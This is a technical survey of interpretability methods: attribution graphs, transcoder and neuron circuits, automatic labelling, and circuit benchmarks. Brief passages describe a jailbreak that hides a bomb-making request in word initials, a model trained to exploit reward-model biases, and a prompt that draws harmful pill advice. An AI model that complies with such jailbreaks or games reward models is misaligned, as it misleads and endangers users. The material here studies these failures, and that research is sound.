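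### The procedure

Most of the tests change a supernode, a group of features with a similar role. *Circuit Tracing* describes the procedure, called constrained patching:

1. Group and label the features, and read from the graph which other groups should change. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their groups and labels before measuring any effects.
2. Multiply the activation of every feature in the group by a factor $M$, and calculate how this changes the MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers.
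3. Overwrite the MLP outputs in that range with the changed values, then let the original model compute everything after it. The attention weights usually keep their recorded values.
4. Record the activation of each other group as a fraction of its original value, along with the new output probabilities.

Adding a feature's decoder vectors at every layer could count its effect twice. A cross-layer feature may write to layers 2 and 3, but in the original model the layer-3 output may partly result from the layer-2 output. Fixing the MLP outputs in advance avoids this double counting.

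It also nearly guarantees some of the results. If the edge from $s$ to $t$ has weight $A_{s\to t}$, multiplying the source by $M$ changes the target's pre-activation by about $(M-1)\,A_{s\to t}$. Suppose B has a pre-activation of 5, of which A supplies 3. Setting A to zero lowers it to 2. Multiplying A by −1 makes its contribution −3, so the pre-activation falls to −1 and B switches off. When B lies inside the patched range, this only confirms the graph's arithmetic. A more meaningful test is whether the change in B affects later features and the output as predicted. Lindsey and colleagues consider the effect on the model's output the most important evidence.

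### Strength, layers, groups and attention

Researchers choose the factor $M$. Setting features to zero is often too weak to change the answer, so Ameisen and colleagues usually multiply by −1 or a more negative number. In the graph for the acronym "DAG", multiplying the group for saying "A" by −1 had only a minor effect, but −5 had a clear one. That group contained one feature, compared with six in the group for saying "D". Adding features from another prompt often requires activations well above the normal level. To make Claude 3.5 Haiku give synonyms instead of antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues used six times the normal activation, although about four times was enough to change the answer in English, French and Chinese.

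Ameisen and colleagues suspect that such high strengths are necessary because the chosen features are only part of the mechanism. But interventions this strong may also push the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text, so a result that appears only at high strength is weaker evidence.

They tried several ranges of layers for the intervention and published the result from the range that suppressed the output most. Researchers can also use a graph to predict which layers should matter. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" act mainly through groups in layer 13 and later. As the range extends to later layers, the effect of suppressing these features should level off before layer 13 and then shrink, because the longer range overwrites the groups that pass the effect on.

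An intervention can give opposite results depending on whether attention is frozen. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that hides a request for bomb-making instructions in the initials of four words. The model starts to comply, then begins its second sentence with "However" and refuses. The graph links this change to "new sentence" features. When the researchers set these features to zero, the model mostly refused without saying "However" if attention was frozen, but went on complying if attention could change. The important influence passed through the attention weights, which the graph doesn't explain.

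### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

The graph shows both a two-step path and direct positive connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". On the two-step path, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a "say a capital" group. The "Texas" features and the "say a capital" group together promote "say Austin".

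Lindsey and colleagues first suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital. The state and the request for a capital therefore seem to be separate parts of the computation.

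The researchers then replaced the intermediate step, Texas, with California. They took the California features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features, the model answered "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with other places also worked, although places that are not US states sometimes needed stronger activation.

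The swap is better evidence than the suppression, because many kinds of damage can make "Austin" less likely, but few would make the model give the capital of a particular other state. The answer changed even though "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so the direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" was too weak to determine the answer after the swap. The result doesn't show how much each path contributes when the model runs without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that real two-step reasoning coexists with a shortcut.

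### Swapping all fifty states

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran the same kind of swap on Gemma 2 2B, using a public cross-layer transcoder and an automatic method for grouping features. For each of the $50 \times 49 = 2{,}450$ ordered pairs of states, they suppressed the first state's features, amplified the second's, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. They let attention change, so the results include effects that freezing attention would exclude.

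They also tested three other kinds of two-step question. As a control, they used random features from outside the labelled groups, with the same number in each layer.

| The prompt asks for | Pairs | Labelled groups succeed | Random features succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| The author of a book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
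| The founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| The first name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These figures use the best result for each pair across seven combinations of feature groups (city, state and capital, alone or together) and a range of strengths. The random features had a similar search, so extra attempts alone can't explain the gap. However, some combinations amplify features for the answer itself, and these swaps can succeed even if the model has no intermediate "state" step. The 72.8% is therefore stronger evidence of control over the answer than of the two-step path.

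In three of the four domains, interventions on random features, used as controls, suppressed the original answer more than interventions on the labelled features did, but they rarely produced the intended new answer. A drop in the original answer's probability is therefore weak evidence for a graph unless researchers compare it with the drop from a similar random intervention.

Swapping the features with the most influence in the graph, regardless of their meaning, also rarely worked. With Dallas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the source, Birardi and Paulo's groups of features succeeded 40 times and hand-labelled groups succeeded 38 times. The most influential features succeeded at most 6 times, even with about 100 features per swap.

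### When only part of the explanation holds

Claude 3.5 Haiku replies that it can't find a record of "Michael Batkin" when asked which sport he plays. In the graph, "unknown name" features and features that are active in any conversation with the assistant both promote "can't answer" features. For Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress both the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features.

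Some interventions supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt did not make the model refuse, as the graph suggested it should. The successful interventions also worked only at high strengths. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the features capture only part of the mechanism.

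The account still helped researchers investigate a naturally occurring error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. This supports the explanation that recognising a name can prevent a refusal even when the model lacks the answer.

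A successful intervention can also make a path seem more important than it is. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One of these biases was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, features for reward-model biases contributed only weakly, less than ordinary cooking features did. Yet suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". If two answers are almost equally likely, removing a small contribution can change which one the model gives.

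### How well graphs predict perturbations in general

Individual case studies can't show how often an attribution graph is right. Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter.

*Circuit Tracing* reports several broader checks. In one, the full replacement model's next token matches the original model's about 50% of the time, but this check compares only the models' outputs.

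Another check tests whether a feature's influence in the graph predicts the effect of removing it. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature, one at a time, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A feature's total influence over all paths predicted the size of this change better than its direct edge to the output, and both were better predictors than its activation. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72.

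This correlation is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The patched range extended two layers beyond the removed feature, and direct effects within that range are nearly guaranteed to match the graph. The comparison also used absolute values, because influence has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the graph correctly predicted the direction of each effect.

The most demanding check applies the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original, with attention frozen in both, and compares the resulting changes in their internal states. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the error is measured relative to the squared length of the original's change, a cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. Most of the error at that layer therefore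 probably comes from a difference in direction rather than size.

The disagreement between the local model and the original grows with every layer. The error in a disturbance's direction grows gradually, while the error in its size can become very large. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation scale causes the errors in size, because the local model can't rescale a disturbance as the original does. Larger transcoders reconstruct ordinary activations better, but they did slightly worse on direction and had larger errors in size.

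The successful case studies don't contradict these results, because their tests are much less demanding. Researchers change many features at once, choose the layers with the strongest effect, and check whether other groups of features become more or less active. Ameisen and colleagues call this validation very coarse. A graph can pass such tests and still predict poorly how much a particular feature will change ten layers later.

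### Mechanisms that other methods had found

Researchers can also test graphs on behaviours they already understand from other methods. For example, Nikankin and colleagues had studied individual neurons involved in addition and found many parallel rules of thumb, some for the size of the sum and others for its last digit. The graph of "36+59" in Claude 3.5 Haiku has the same general structure but also includes "lookup table" features.

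Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6 in an addition problem. The path for the last digit weakened, the path for the approximate size stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The new last digit matches that of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. These results are good evidence that the two paths are separate, but the exact digit is harder to predict.

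The lookup features also work outside arithmetic problems. A model completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* can predict the year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in such a citation. When they replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

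Independent work with sparse autoencoders also supports the features for known and unknown names. Ferrando and colleagues had found features that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names and affect whether a model treats a question as answerable.

Other groups have done few replications with cross-layer transcoders so far. Draye and colleagues list Merullo and colleagues' replication of the mechanism for comparing years, and a multilingual analysis by Harrasse and colleagues. Comparing years is a good choice because earlier researchers had found a circuit for it without transcoders. Open tools such as the circuit-tracer library from Hanna and colleagues should make further tests easier.

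### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the attribution graph, "rabbit" traces back to features at the line break, where features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. Because language models write one token at a time, the model could have written most of that line before computing a rhyme.

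Hanna and Ameisen's (2026) study of rhyme planning uses two conditions to judge whether a model is planning. As Birardi and Paulo describe them, the model's internal features must predict the later word before the model writes it, and they must causally affect that word. Both conditions are necessary because a feature might predict a word without the model using it, and a strong intervention might force a word that the model had never planned.

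The rabbit example meets both conditions. The features were active before the line began, and changing them at the line break altered the probability of the last word. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed words earlier in the line to suit an ending in "habit". This result goes beyond the two conditions because it shows that the planned word influences how the model builds the line.

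Lindsey and colleagues also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the corresponding word 70% of the time. This shows that the model can often write toward a given word, but not that it had planned a word of its own in those poems. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either the transcoder lacked the right features or the model did not plan.

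### Skipped steps

Another problem is that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can give the right output while leaving out a step. Suppose layer 1 of a model turns "Dallas" into "Texas" and layer 2 turns "Texas" into "Austin". A CLT could use one feature for each step, or a single feature that responds to "Dallas" and writes "Texas" to the output of the first MLP and "Austin" to the output of the second.

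Both versions reproduce both MLP outputs perfectly. But the sparsity penalty is about $\lambda$ for each strongly active feature, however many layers the feature writes to. The first version therefore has a penalty of about $2\lambda$ and the second only $\lambda$, so training favours the version that skips a step. The two differ only when something changes the intermediate result:

| | Original model | CLT with two features | CLT with one feature |
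|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | Austin | Austin | Austin |
| "Texas" replaced by "California" after layer 1 | Sacramento | Sacramento | Austin |

Suppressing "Dallas" wouldn't expose the error, because that removes "Austin" in all three cases. A researcher would have to change "Texas", but might not think to, because the faulty graph has no separate "Texas" node.

One example may be the interaction between Copenhagen and Denmark features, which is missing from the CLT graph by Ameisen and colleagues. The problem may also affect how we read the Dallas graph. Its direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" could be a real shortcut in the model, or it could come from a feature that writes the result of a later step. The California swap confirms the path through "Texas" but doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

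CLTs must reproduce the output of every MLP, not just the final answer, and they train on varied text. Ameisen and colleagues hope that this limits the problem. It rules out many wrong mechanisms, but not the one in the table, which also reproduces every MLP's output.

Their perturbation tests provide a stronger reply. If skipped steps made CLTs much less faithful overall, per-layer transcoders should do clearly better, because their features can't write to later layers. Cosine similarity was broadly comparable for the two types. Per-layer transcoders had a smaller squared error one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest ones the errors then grew slightly faster. CLTs therefore don't seem worse on average, although we can't tell from an average whether a particular graph has left out a step.

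Comparing the two types of graph on the same prompt can help, because researchers can then test in the original model any step that appears only in the per-layer graph. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest training transcoders directly for mechanistic faithfulness. A training objective that compared responses to disturbances could penalise the one-feature solution, which reconstruction error and sparsity can't do.

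## Tracing circuits through individual neurons

Tracing circuits through the model's own MLP neurons requires no transcoder, so there is nothing extra to train and there are no error nodes or skipped steps. Researchers turned to learned features because single neurons are hard to interpret and neuron circuits seemed too large to read. Arora and colleagues argue that these circuits looked large because earlier studies counted the wrong units and scored them with a weaker method.

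### Features against neurons in subject–verb agreement

The standard comparison comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. A model reads the beginning of a sentence and must choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. The benchmark has four types of sentence:

| Sentence type | Prompt | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
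| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

The counterfactual prompt changes the grammatical number of the subject, for example from "The parents" to "The parent". In the two "across" types, another noun stands between the subject and the verb, so a model that relied on the nearest noun would often be wrong. For each type, researchers find a circuit using 300 pairs of prompts and test it on 40 other pairs.

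Marks and colleagues ran the test on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They scored nodes with integrated gradients over activations and used mean ablation. Fewer than 100 sparse-autoencoder features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. Ablating a few features destroyed the performance, while it took hundreds of ablated neurons to do the same.

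Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the experiment with relevance patching (RelP) on three of the four sentence types and got the same two numbers. RelP's feature circuits were about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients, and its neuron circuits were somewhat more faithful. But they used the same model and autoencoders, so this tested the attribution method more than the advantage of features.

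The comparison also favours features in one respect, because feature circuits may include error nodes, each of which is a whole vector but counts as a single node. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair to neurons and also tested circuits without error nodes. Removing those in the residual stream severely damaged performance, while removing those in the attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

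### Measuring neurons before the down-projection

Marks and colleagues call any coordinate of a vector inside the model a "neuron", whether or not a nonlinear function produced it. For an MLP, they count the coordinates of its output, after the down-projection, as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead count the activations just before the down-projection.

Suppose only one neuron in an MLP is active, with an activation of 2, and the down-projection multiplies it by the vector $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. The MLP's output is then $(1, 1, 1, 1)$. A circuit made of output coordinates needs all four to capture the signal from this one neuron.

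The axes of the output are also largely arbitrary. We could rotate the residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would compute the same function. After a suitable rotation, the output in the example would be $(2, 0, 0, 0)$, and one coordinate would be enough to describe it. We can't rotate the activations inside the MLP this way, because SiLU and the gate's product act on each entry separately. Elhage and colleagues call a set of axes that the architecture singles out a privileged basis.

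Arora and colleagues compared circuits made of activations with circuits made of output coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B. With integrated gradients, the activation circuits were about 100 times smaller, although the model has 3.5 times as many activations as output coordinates. Circuits of sparse-autoencoder features were somewhat smaller still, but this difference disappeared when RelP replaced integrated gradients. With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons was nearly perfectly faithful and complete. RelP also needed only one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients.

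They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the difference, and the distribution of scores is consistent with this. Attribution scores vary more for activations than for output coordinates and include more extreme values, so a few top neurons account for more of the effect. High-scoring activations are also spread fairly evenly across layers, whereas high-scoring output coordinates are concentrated in the last two.

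Tests on Gemma 2 gave similar results. In the 2-billion-parameter model, measuring before the down-projection again made circuits about 100 times smaller. The neurons came close to autoencoders with 16,000 and 65,000 features, and in the 9-billion-parameter model they were competitive with 16,000-feature autoencoders. The Gemma results are described more cautiously than the Llama results, and "competitive" may still mean slightly larger circuits.

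The Llama result is good evidence that a small circuit on this task doesn't require learned features, particularly since the feature circuits could again include error nodes. But the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism, because each test ablates only units of the type being compared. The neuron tests leave the attention heads working, and those heads have to carry the subject's number to the verb.

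A small circuit is also not necessarily easy to interpret. Marks and colleagues found that crowdworkers rated sparse features as significantly more interpretable than neurons, although those neurons included coordinates without a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues examined a 500-neuron circuit for sentences with a prepositional phrase. Around the subject, they found middle-layer neurons that respond to number, including one that activates on plural nouns in several languages. At the last noun, they found late-layer neurons that respond to the form of the coming verb. Yet the automatic description of the highest-scoring neuron at the subject mentions the Portuguese word "podem" for one sign of its activation and "direct references to objects or concepts" for the other.

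### Circuits without counterfactual prompts

Ordinary text does not come in matched pairs, so Arora and colleagues also scored neurons using only the original prompts, with zero in place of the counterfactual activation. Neurons again gave smaller circuits than the alternatives, and RelP needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients did. The result held with both mean and zero ablation.

The experiment doesn't use a counterfactual prompt, but its prompts still follow fixed templates. The metric still subtracts the logit of the wrong verb, so the researcher must know in advance which alternative to compare.

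Another group has since used the same scores on other models. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed agreement through the training of Pythia-1B and ten versions of Pythia-410M that started from different random seeds. They used RelP to propose neurons, then tested the proposals by intervention. Let $G$ be the average log-probability of the original prompt's verb minus that of the counterfactual prompt's verb. With $b$ for the original prompt and $s$ for the counterfactual one, they define

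$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow \text{mean}}}{G^{b}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^{b} - G^{s}}$$

where the arrow means that the neurons in $C$ take their mean or counterfactual values on the original prompt. If $G$ is 3.5 on the original prompt and −3.5 on the counterfactual one, a set of neurons that brings it to zero has a sufficiency of 0.5. At that point, the model on average no longer prefers either verb.

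In the final version of Pythia-1B, 18 neurons and one attention head form what Yao and colleagues call the primary channel for agreement. They found this circuit on sentences with a prepositional phrase, and it also worked on other sentence types and on examples from Wikipedia. The neuron count isn't directly comparable with the 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M, though it is much lower. Unlike a faithfulness test, the sufficiency test leaves the rest of the model running normally and measures only whether the chosen neurons can change the verb.

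The circuit also kept changing after the behaviour had stabilised. Pythia-1B reached 99% accuracy by step 2,000 of 143,000. To reach 50% on both measures, Yao and colleagues needed 42 of the top-ranked neurons at the subject at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. All 21 neurons from step 18,000 were among the earlier 42, and 18 of them remained at the end of training. Meanwhile, control shifted from two attention heads to a third. Following a circuit through training would be much harder with learned features, since each checkpoint could need its own autoencoder.

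### Attribution flow along an edge

To find out how neurons influence each other, Arora and colleagues run the RelP backward pass from a target neuron instead of from the metric. For a source neuron $s$ with activation $a_s$ and a target neuron $t$ with activation $a_t$, the edge score is

$$\text{RelP}_{s \to t} = a_s\, \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}$$

where the derivative uses the same linearised operations as before. This says how much of the target's activation comes from the source, but not whether the target matters to the answer. They therefore convert the score into an attribution flow:

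$$\text{Flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{\text{RelP}_{s \to t}}{a_t}\; \text{RelP}_t$$

The fraction is the source's share of the target's activation, and $\text{RelP}_t$ is the target's own attribution score for the metric.

Suppose the target has an activation of −2 and contributes +3 to the metric. A source that supplies −0.5 of the activation has a share of 0.25, so its flow is +0.75. The raw edge score is negative, although the source supports the answer. Dividing by the target's activation, $a_t$, corrects the sign, which matters because neurons in a gated MLP can have positive or negative activations.

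The derivative gives the source's total effect on the target, or only its direct effect if the researcher blocks the gradient at the MLPs in between. Total effects can count the same influence twice. If neuron A affects neuron C only through neuron B, that influence appears on both the edge from A to C and the edge from B to C.

Arora and colleagues compared direct-effect RelP, total-effect RelP and integrated gradients with ten steps. They began with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, kept the edges with the largest flows, and dropped any neuron left with no incoming or no outgoing edges. Direct-effect RelP did best at every circuit size and reached above 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges.

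They describe 100,000 edges as 10% of the candidates, but by their own count the share is at least 20%. Edges run only forward, so 1,000 neurons have at most $1{,}000 \times 999 / 2 = 499{,}500$ possible edges, which matches their figure of up to 500,000. The 10% would be correct if every pair were counted in both directions, giving about a million candidates, or if the real number of edges were closer to 50,000.

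In either case, the graph is far too large to read. The test is also a weak check on edges, because as described it ablates neurons that have dropped out of the graph, not individual connections. A wrong edge between two neurons that both stay in the circuit doesn't affect the score. The result supports using direct effects to choose which neurons stay connected, but it is weaker evidence that each remaining edge is real.

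### State capitals in the neuron basis

Lindsey and colleagues had carried out the Dallas study with transcoder features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Arora and colleagues then repeated it with the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They wrote 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and traced each from the sum of the five highest logits, without a counterfactual prompt. They kept a neuron in the graph if its score was at least 0.5% of that sum.

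For Dallas, this left 257 neurons. The researchers read automatically generated descriptions of them, selected 23 by hand and sorted these into six groups: six for "capital", six for "state", two for "Dallas", two for "Texas", four for "say a capital" and three for "say Austin". These groups match those in the original study.

To test a group, they multiplied its activations by a factor between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's most likely next token. Scaling any group except "state" could change that token. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capitals of other states.

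The study also tested one neuron on all 50 questions, a layer 23 neuron with the highest attribution score in the "say a capital" group. Scaling this neuron's activation alone, by a factor between 0 and 2, changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions. This is the study's strongest result, because the neuron was identified from one example and had a consistent effect on many. It also shows that the model can identify the right state but fail to name its capital, as we would expect if it computes the two separately.

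The six-group diagram depends more on choices made by Arora and colleagues. They knew which groups Lindsey and colleagues had found, picked neurons with meaningful descriptions, and left out 234 others. Steering shows that the selected groups can affect the answer, but not that they account for most of the computation. Arora and colleagues report no faithfulness score for the 23 neurons and no comparison with random neurons. They also did not replace Texas with another state, the intervention that gave the best evidence for an intermediate step in Claude.

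Some group names also describe their neurons only loosely. Of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group, one responds primarily to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, so either might equally belong in the "Texas" group. One of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un".

In an earlier manual step, Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset, at many token positions, because they are always active and seem to carry nothing specific to the task. This step was probably needed because the circuits were traced without a counterfactual prompt, whereas a paired comparison would give a neuron with constant activation a score of zero. Leaving out such neurons makes sense for studying what distinguishes Dallas from Los Angeles, but less sense if the graph is supposed to show everything the model needs to produce an answer.

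Their study of addition relies less on reading descriptions. They traced 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and searched for neurons whose attribution scores separated the problems by the last digit of the sum. In 99.9% of comparisons, one neuron in layer 21 scored higher on a problem whose answer ends in 1 than on a problem whose answer ends in another digit. As a check, they searched for neurons that track the remainder after division by numbers other than 10. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, results stayed close to chance.

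According to its automatic description, that layer-21 neuron responds to the conjunction "and" before lists. This may be accurate for general text, but it omits the neuron's role in addition, so a researcher who chose neurons by their descriptions would probably have missed the neuron.

### Automating the descriptions

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the manual grouping and labelling with an automatic pipeline. It starts from the same RelP graphs but describes a neuron by its role in the traced prompts instead of by the text that activates it most strongly in general. Each neuron gets an attribution profile for each prompt, consisting of two vectors. One gives the share of the neuron's activation that comes from each input token, and the other gives its contribution to each of the top output logits.

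The profiles are meant to capture the influence of distant tokens. In tests on ordinary web text, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A description based on the words around the strongest activations can therefore miss what a neuron in a later layer depends on.

ADAG then groups neurons with similar profiles. For each prompt where both neurons appear, it computes the cosine similarity $A$ of their input vectors and $C$ of their output vectors, sets negative values to zero, and takes the harmonic mean:

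$$S = \frac{2AC}{A + C}$$

Suppose two neurons respond to the same tokens, with $A = 0.9$, but have opposite effects on the output, with a similarity of −0.8. The ordinary mean of these two values is 0.05, but $S$ is zero. A score of zero helps keep neurons that support an answer apart from neurons that oppose it. With 64 groups on the capitals data, almost no pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10.3% of pairs for k-means, a standard clustering method. The researcher still chooses the number of groups.

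A language model writes up to 20 candidate descriptions of a group's inputs and of its outputs. A second model call, the simulator, sees only a description and the prompts, and predicts the group's scores. The pipeline keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the true scores. For eight groups that researchers had assembled by hand for the Dallas question, these were the average correlations:

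| Description of | Human expert | Language model, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Outputs | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The advantage on outputs may be smaller than it looks. The language model could submit 20 attempts and keep the one that scored best on this measure. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the descriptions and simulated the scores, so it may be better at interpreting its own wording than a human's.

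Arora and colleagues then ran the whole pipeline on the capitals questions with 64 groups and set each group's neurons to zero in turn. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. They list 25 groups for this question, and removing any one of 22 of them left that probability between 94% and 99%. Removing the group labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%. Removing the "Dallas Texas" group lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

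These two effects agree with the manual study, but results for other questions fit less well. Removing the "Los Angeles California" group from the question about Los Angeles still left "Sacramento" as the answer at 89.1%. The model may have a more direct route to that answer, or neurons in other groups may also carry information about the state. Ablating one group at a time can't distinguish between these explanations. The Dallas result does not establish that the same kind of group is equally important for every state.

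ADAG has also produced a finding about an unsafe behaviour that researchers had not traced before. An earlier study had found a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful advice about taking pills, along with more than 150 variants that do so at different rates. Arora and colleagues sorted the neurons into 20 groups and calculated how each group's attribution correlated with the rate of harmful advice across the variants. They then steered groups on the original prompt, for which the model gave harmful advice in 28% of runs without steering.

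| Group label | Neurons | Correlation with success rate | Harmful when set to zero | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

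The "pills safety redirect" group, which is active on the word "pills", behaves as its label and correlation suggest. So does the group that responds to "ridiculous", a word in the prompt with no obvious connection to medication. Changing only 13 or 23 neurons had a large effect in both cases. However, 21% of responses were incoherent when the "pills" group was set to zero, compared with 5% normally.

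The prediction fails for the other three groups. Removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice, when it should have made it more common. The "urgent medication reminders" group also had the opposite effect from what its correlation implies, and Arora and colleagues suggest that it handles instruction-following in general. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the rate of harmful advice. So a plausible label and a correlation of −0.57 were not enough to predict even the direction of an intervention's effect.

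## Benchmarks that compare the tracing methods

Research groups have mostly tested their tracing methods on tasks, models and metrics they chose themselves, which makes the results hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, sets common ones. It has a track for circuits, which is the relevant one here, and another for locating single concepts inside activations.

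### Tasks, models and circuit sizes

The circuit track uses four models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model is tested only on the tasks it performs well enough, which leaves eleven model-task combinations.

| Task | What the model must do | Prompts per test set | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | give the name that occurs only once | 1,000 | all four |
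| Arithmetic | add or subtract numbers of up to two digits | 1,000 per operation | Llama |
| Colour questions | choose the letter of a colour stated in the prompt | 50 | Qwen, Gemma, Llama |
| ARC Easy | answer a multiple-choice school science question | 1,188 | Gemma, Llama |
| ARC Challenge | answer a harder question of the same kind | 586 | Llama |

Every prompt comes with fixed counterfactual prompts. For example, one counterfactual for an arithmetic problem uses different numbers, and one for a multiple-choice question puts the answers in a different order. The metric is the usual logit difference, here the logit of the original prompt's correct answer minus the logit of the counterfactual prompt's correct answer.

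Each method uses a training set to score every edge between heads and MLPs. The benchmark then builds circuits with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges, replaces everything outside each circuit with counterfactual activations, and measures faithfulness. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest of these circuits has about 32 edges and the 50% circuit has about 16,000.

Each task has a public test set for developing methods and a private one for the leaderboard. The private indirect-object prompts contain names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

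### Two scores from one curve

Plotting faithfulness $f$ against the share of edges $k$ gives a curve for each method. Mueller and colleagues summarise it with two numbers, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit–model distance (CMD):

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

CPR is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. The benchmark approximates both areas by joining the measured points with straight lines.

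The two scores disagree when a circuit overshoots the full model. Here are three invented curves with fewer sizes than the benchmark uses.

| Method | 0% of edges | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.19 | 0.29 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

Method B leaves out components that make the right answer less likely. In the earlier example with Anna and Mark, the model had a logit difference of 3.5 and the fully ablated model −3.0, so a faithfulness of 1.4 means a logit difference of 6.1, which favors "Anna" much more strongly than the model's does. B therefore has a higher CPR than A, but its CMD is almost six times as large. C has the same CMD as B because CMD treats overshooting and undershooting alike.

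Mueller and colleagues consider CPR suited to finding the components that promote a behaviour, and CMD suited to finding the whole algorithm, including the parts that oppose the answer. They therefore build circuits for CPR by adding the edges with the highest signed scores first, and circuits for CMD by adding the edges with the largest absolute scores first.

The same attributions can do well on CMD and fail on CPR. On the indirect-object task in Qwen-2.5, edge attribution patching (EAP) had a CMD of 0.15, far better than the 0.72 of random circuits, but its CPR of 0.26 was slightly below their 0.28. The sizes of EAP's scores were informative, but ranking the edges by signed score was no better than chance.

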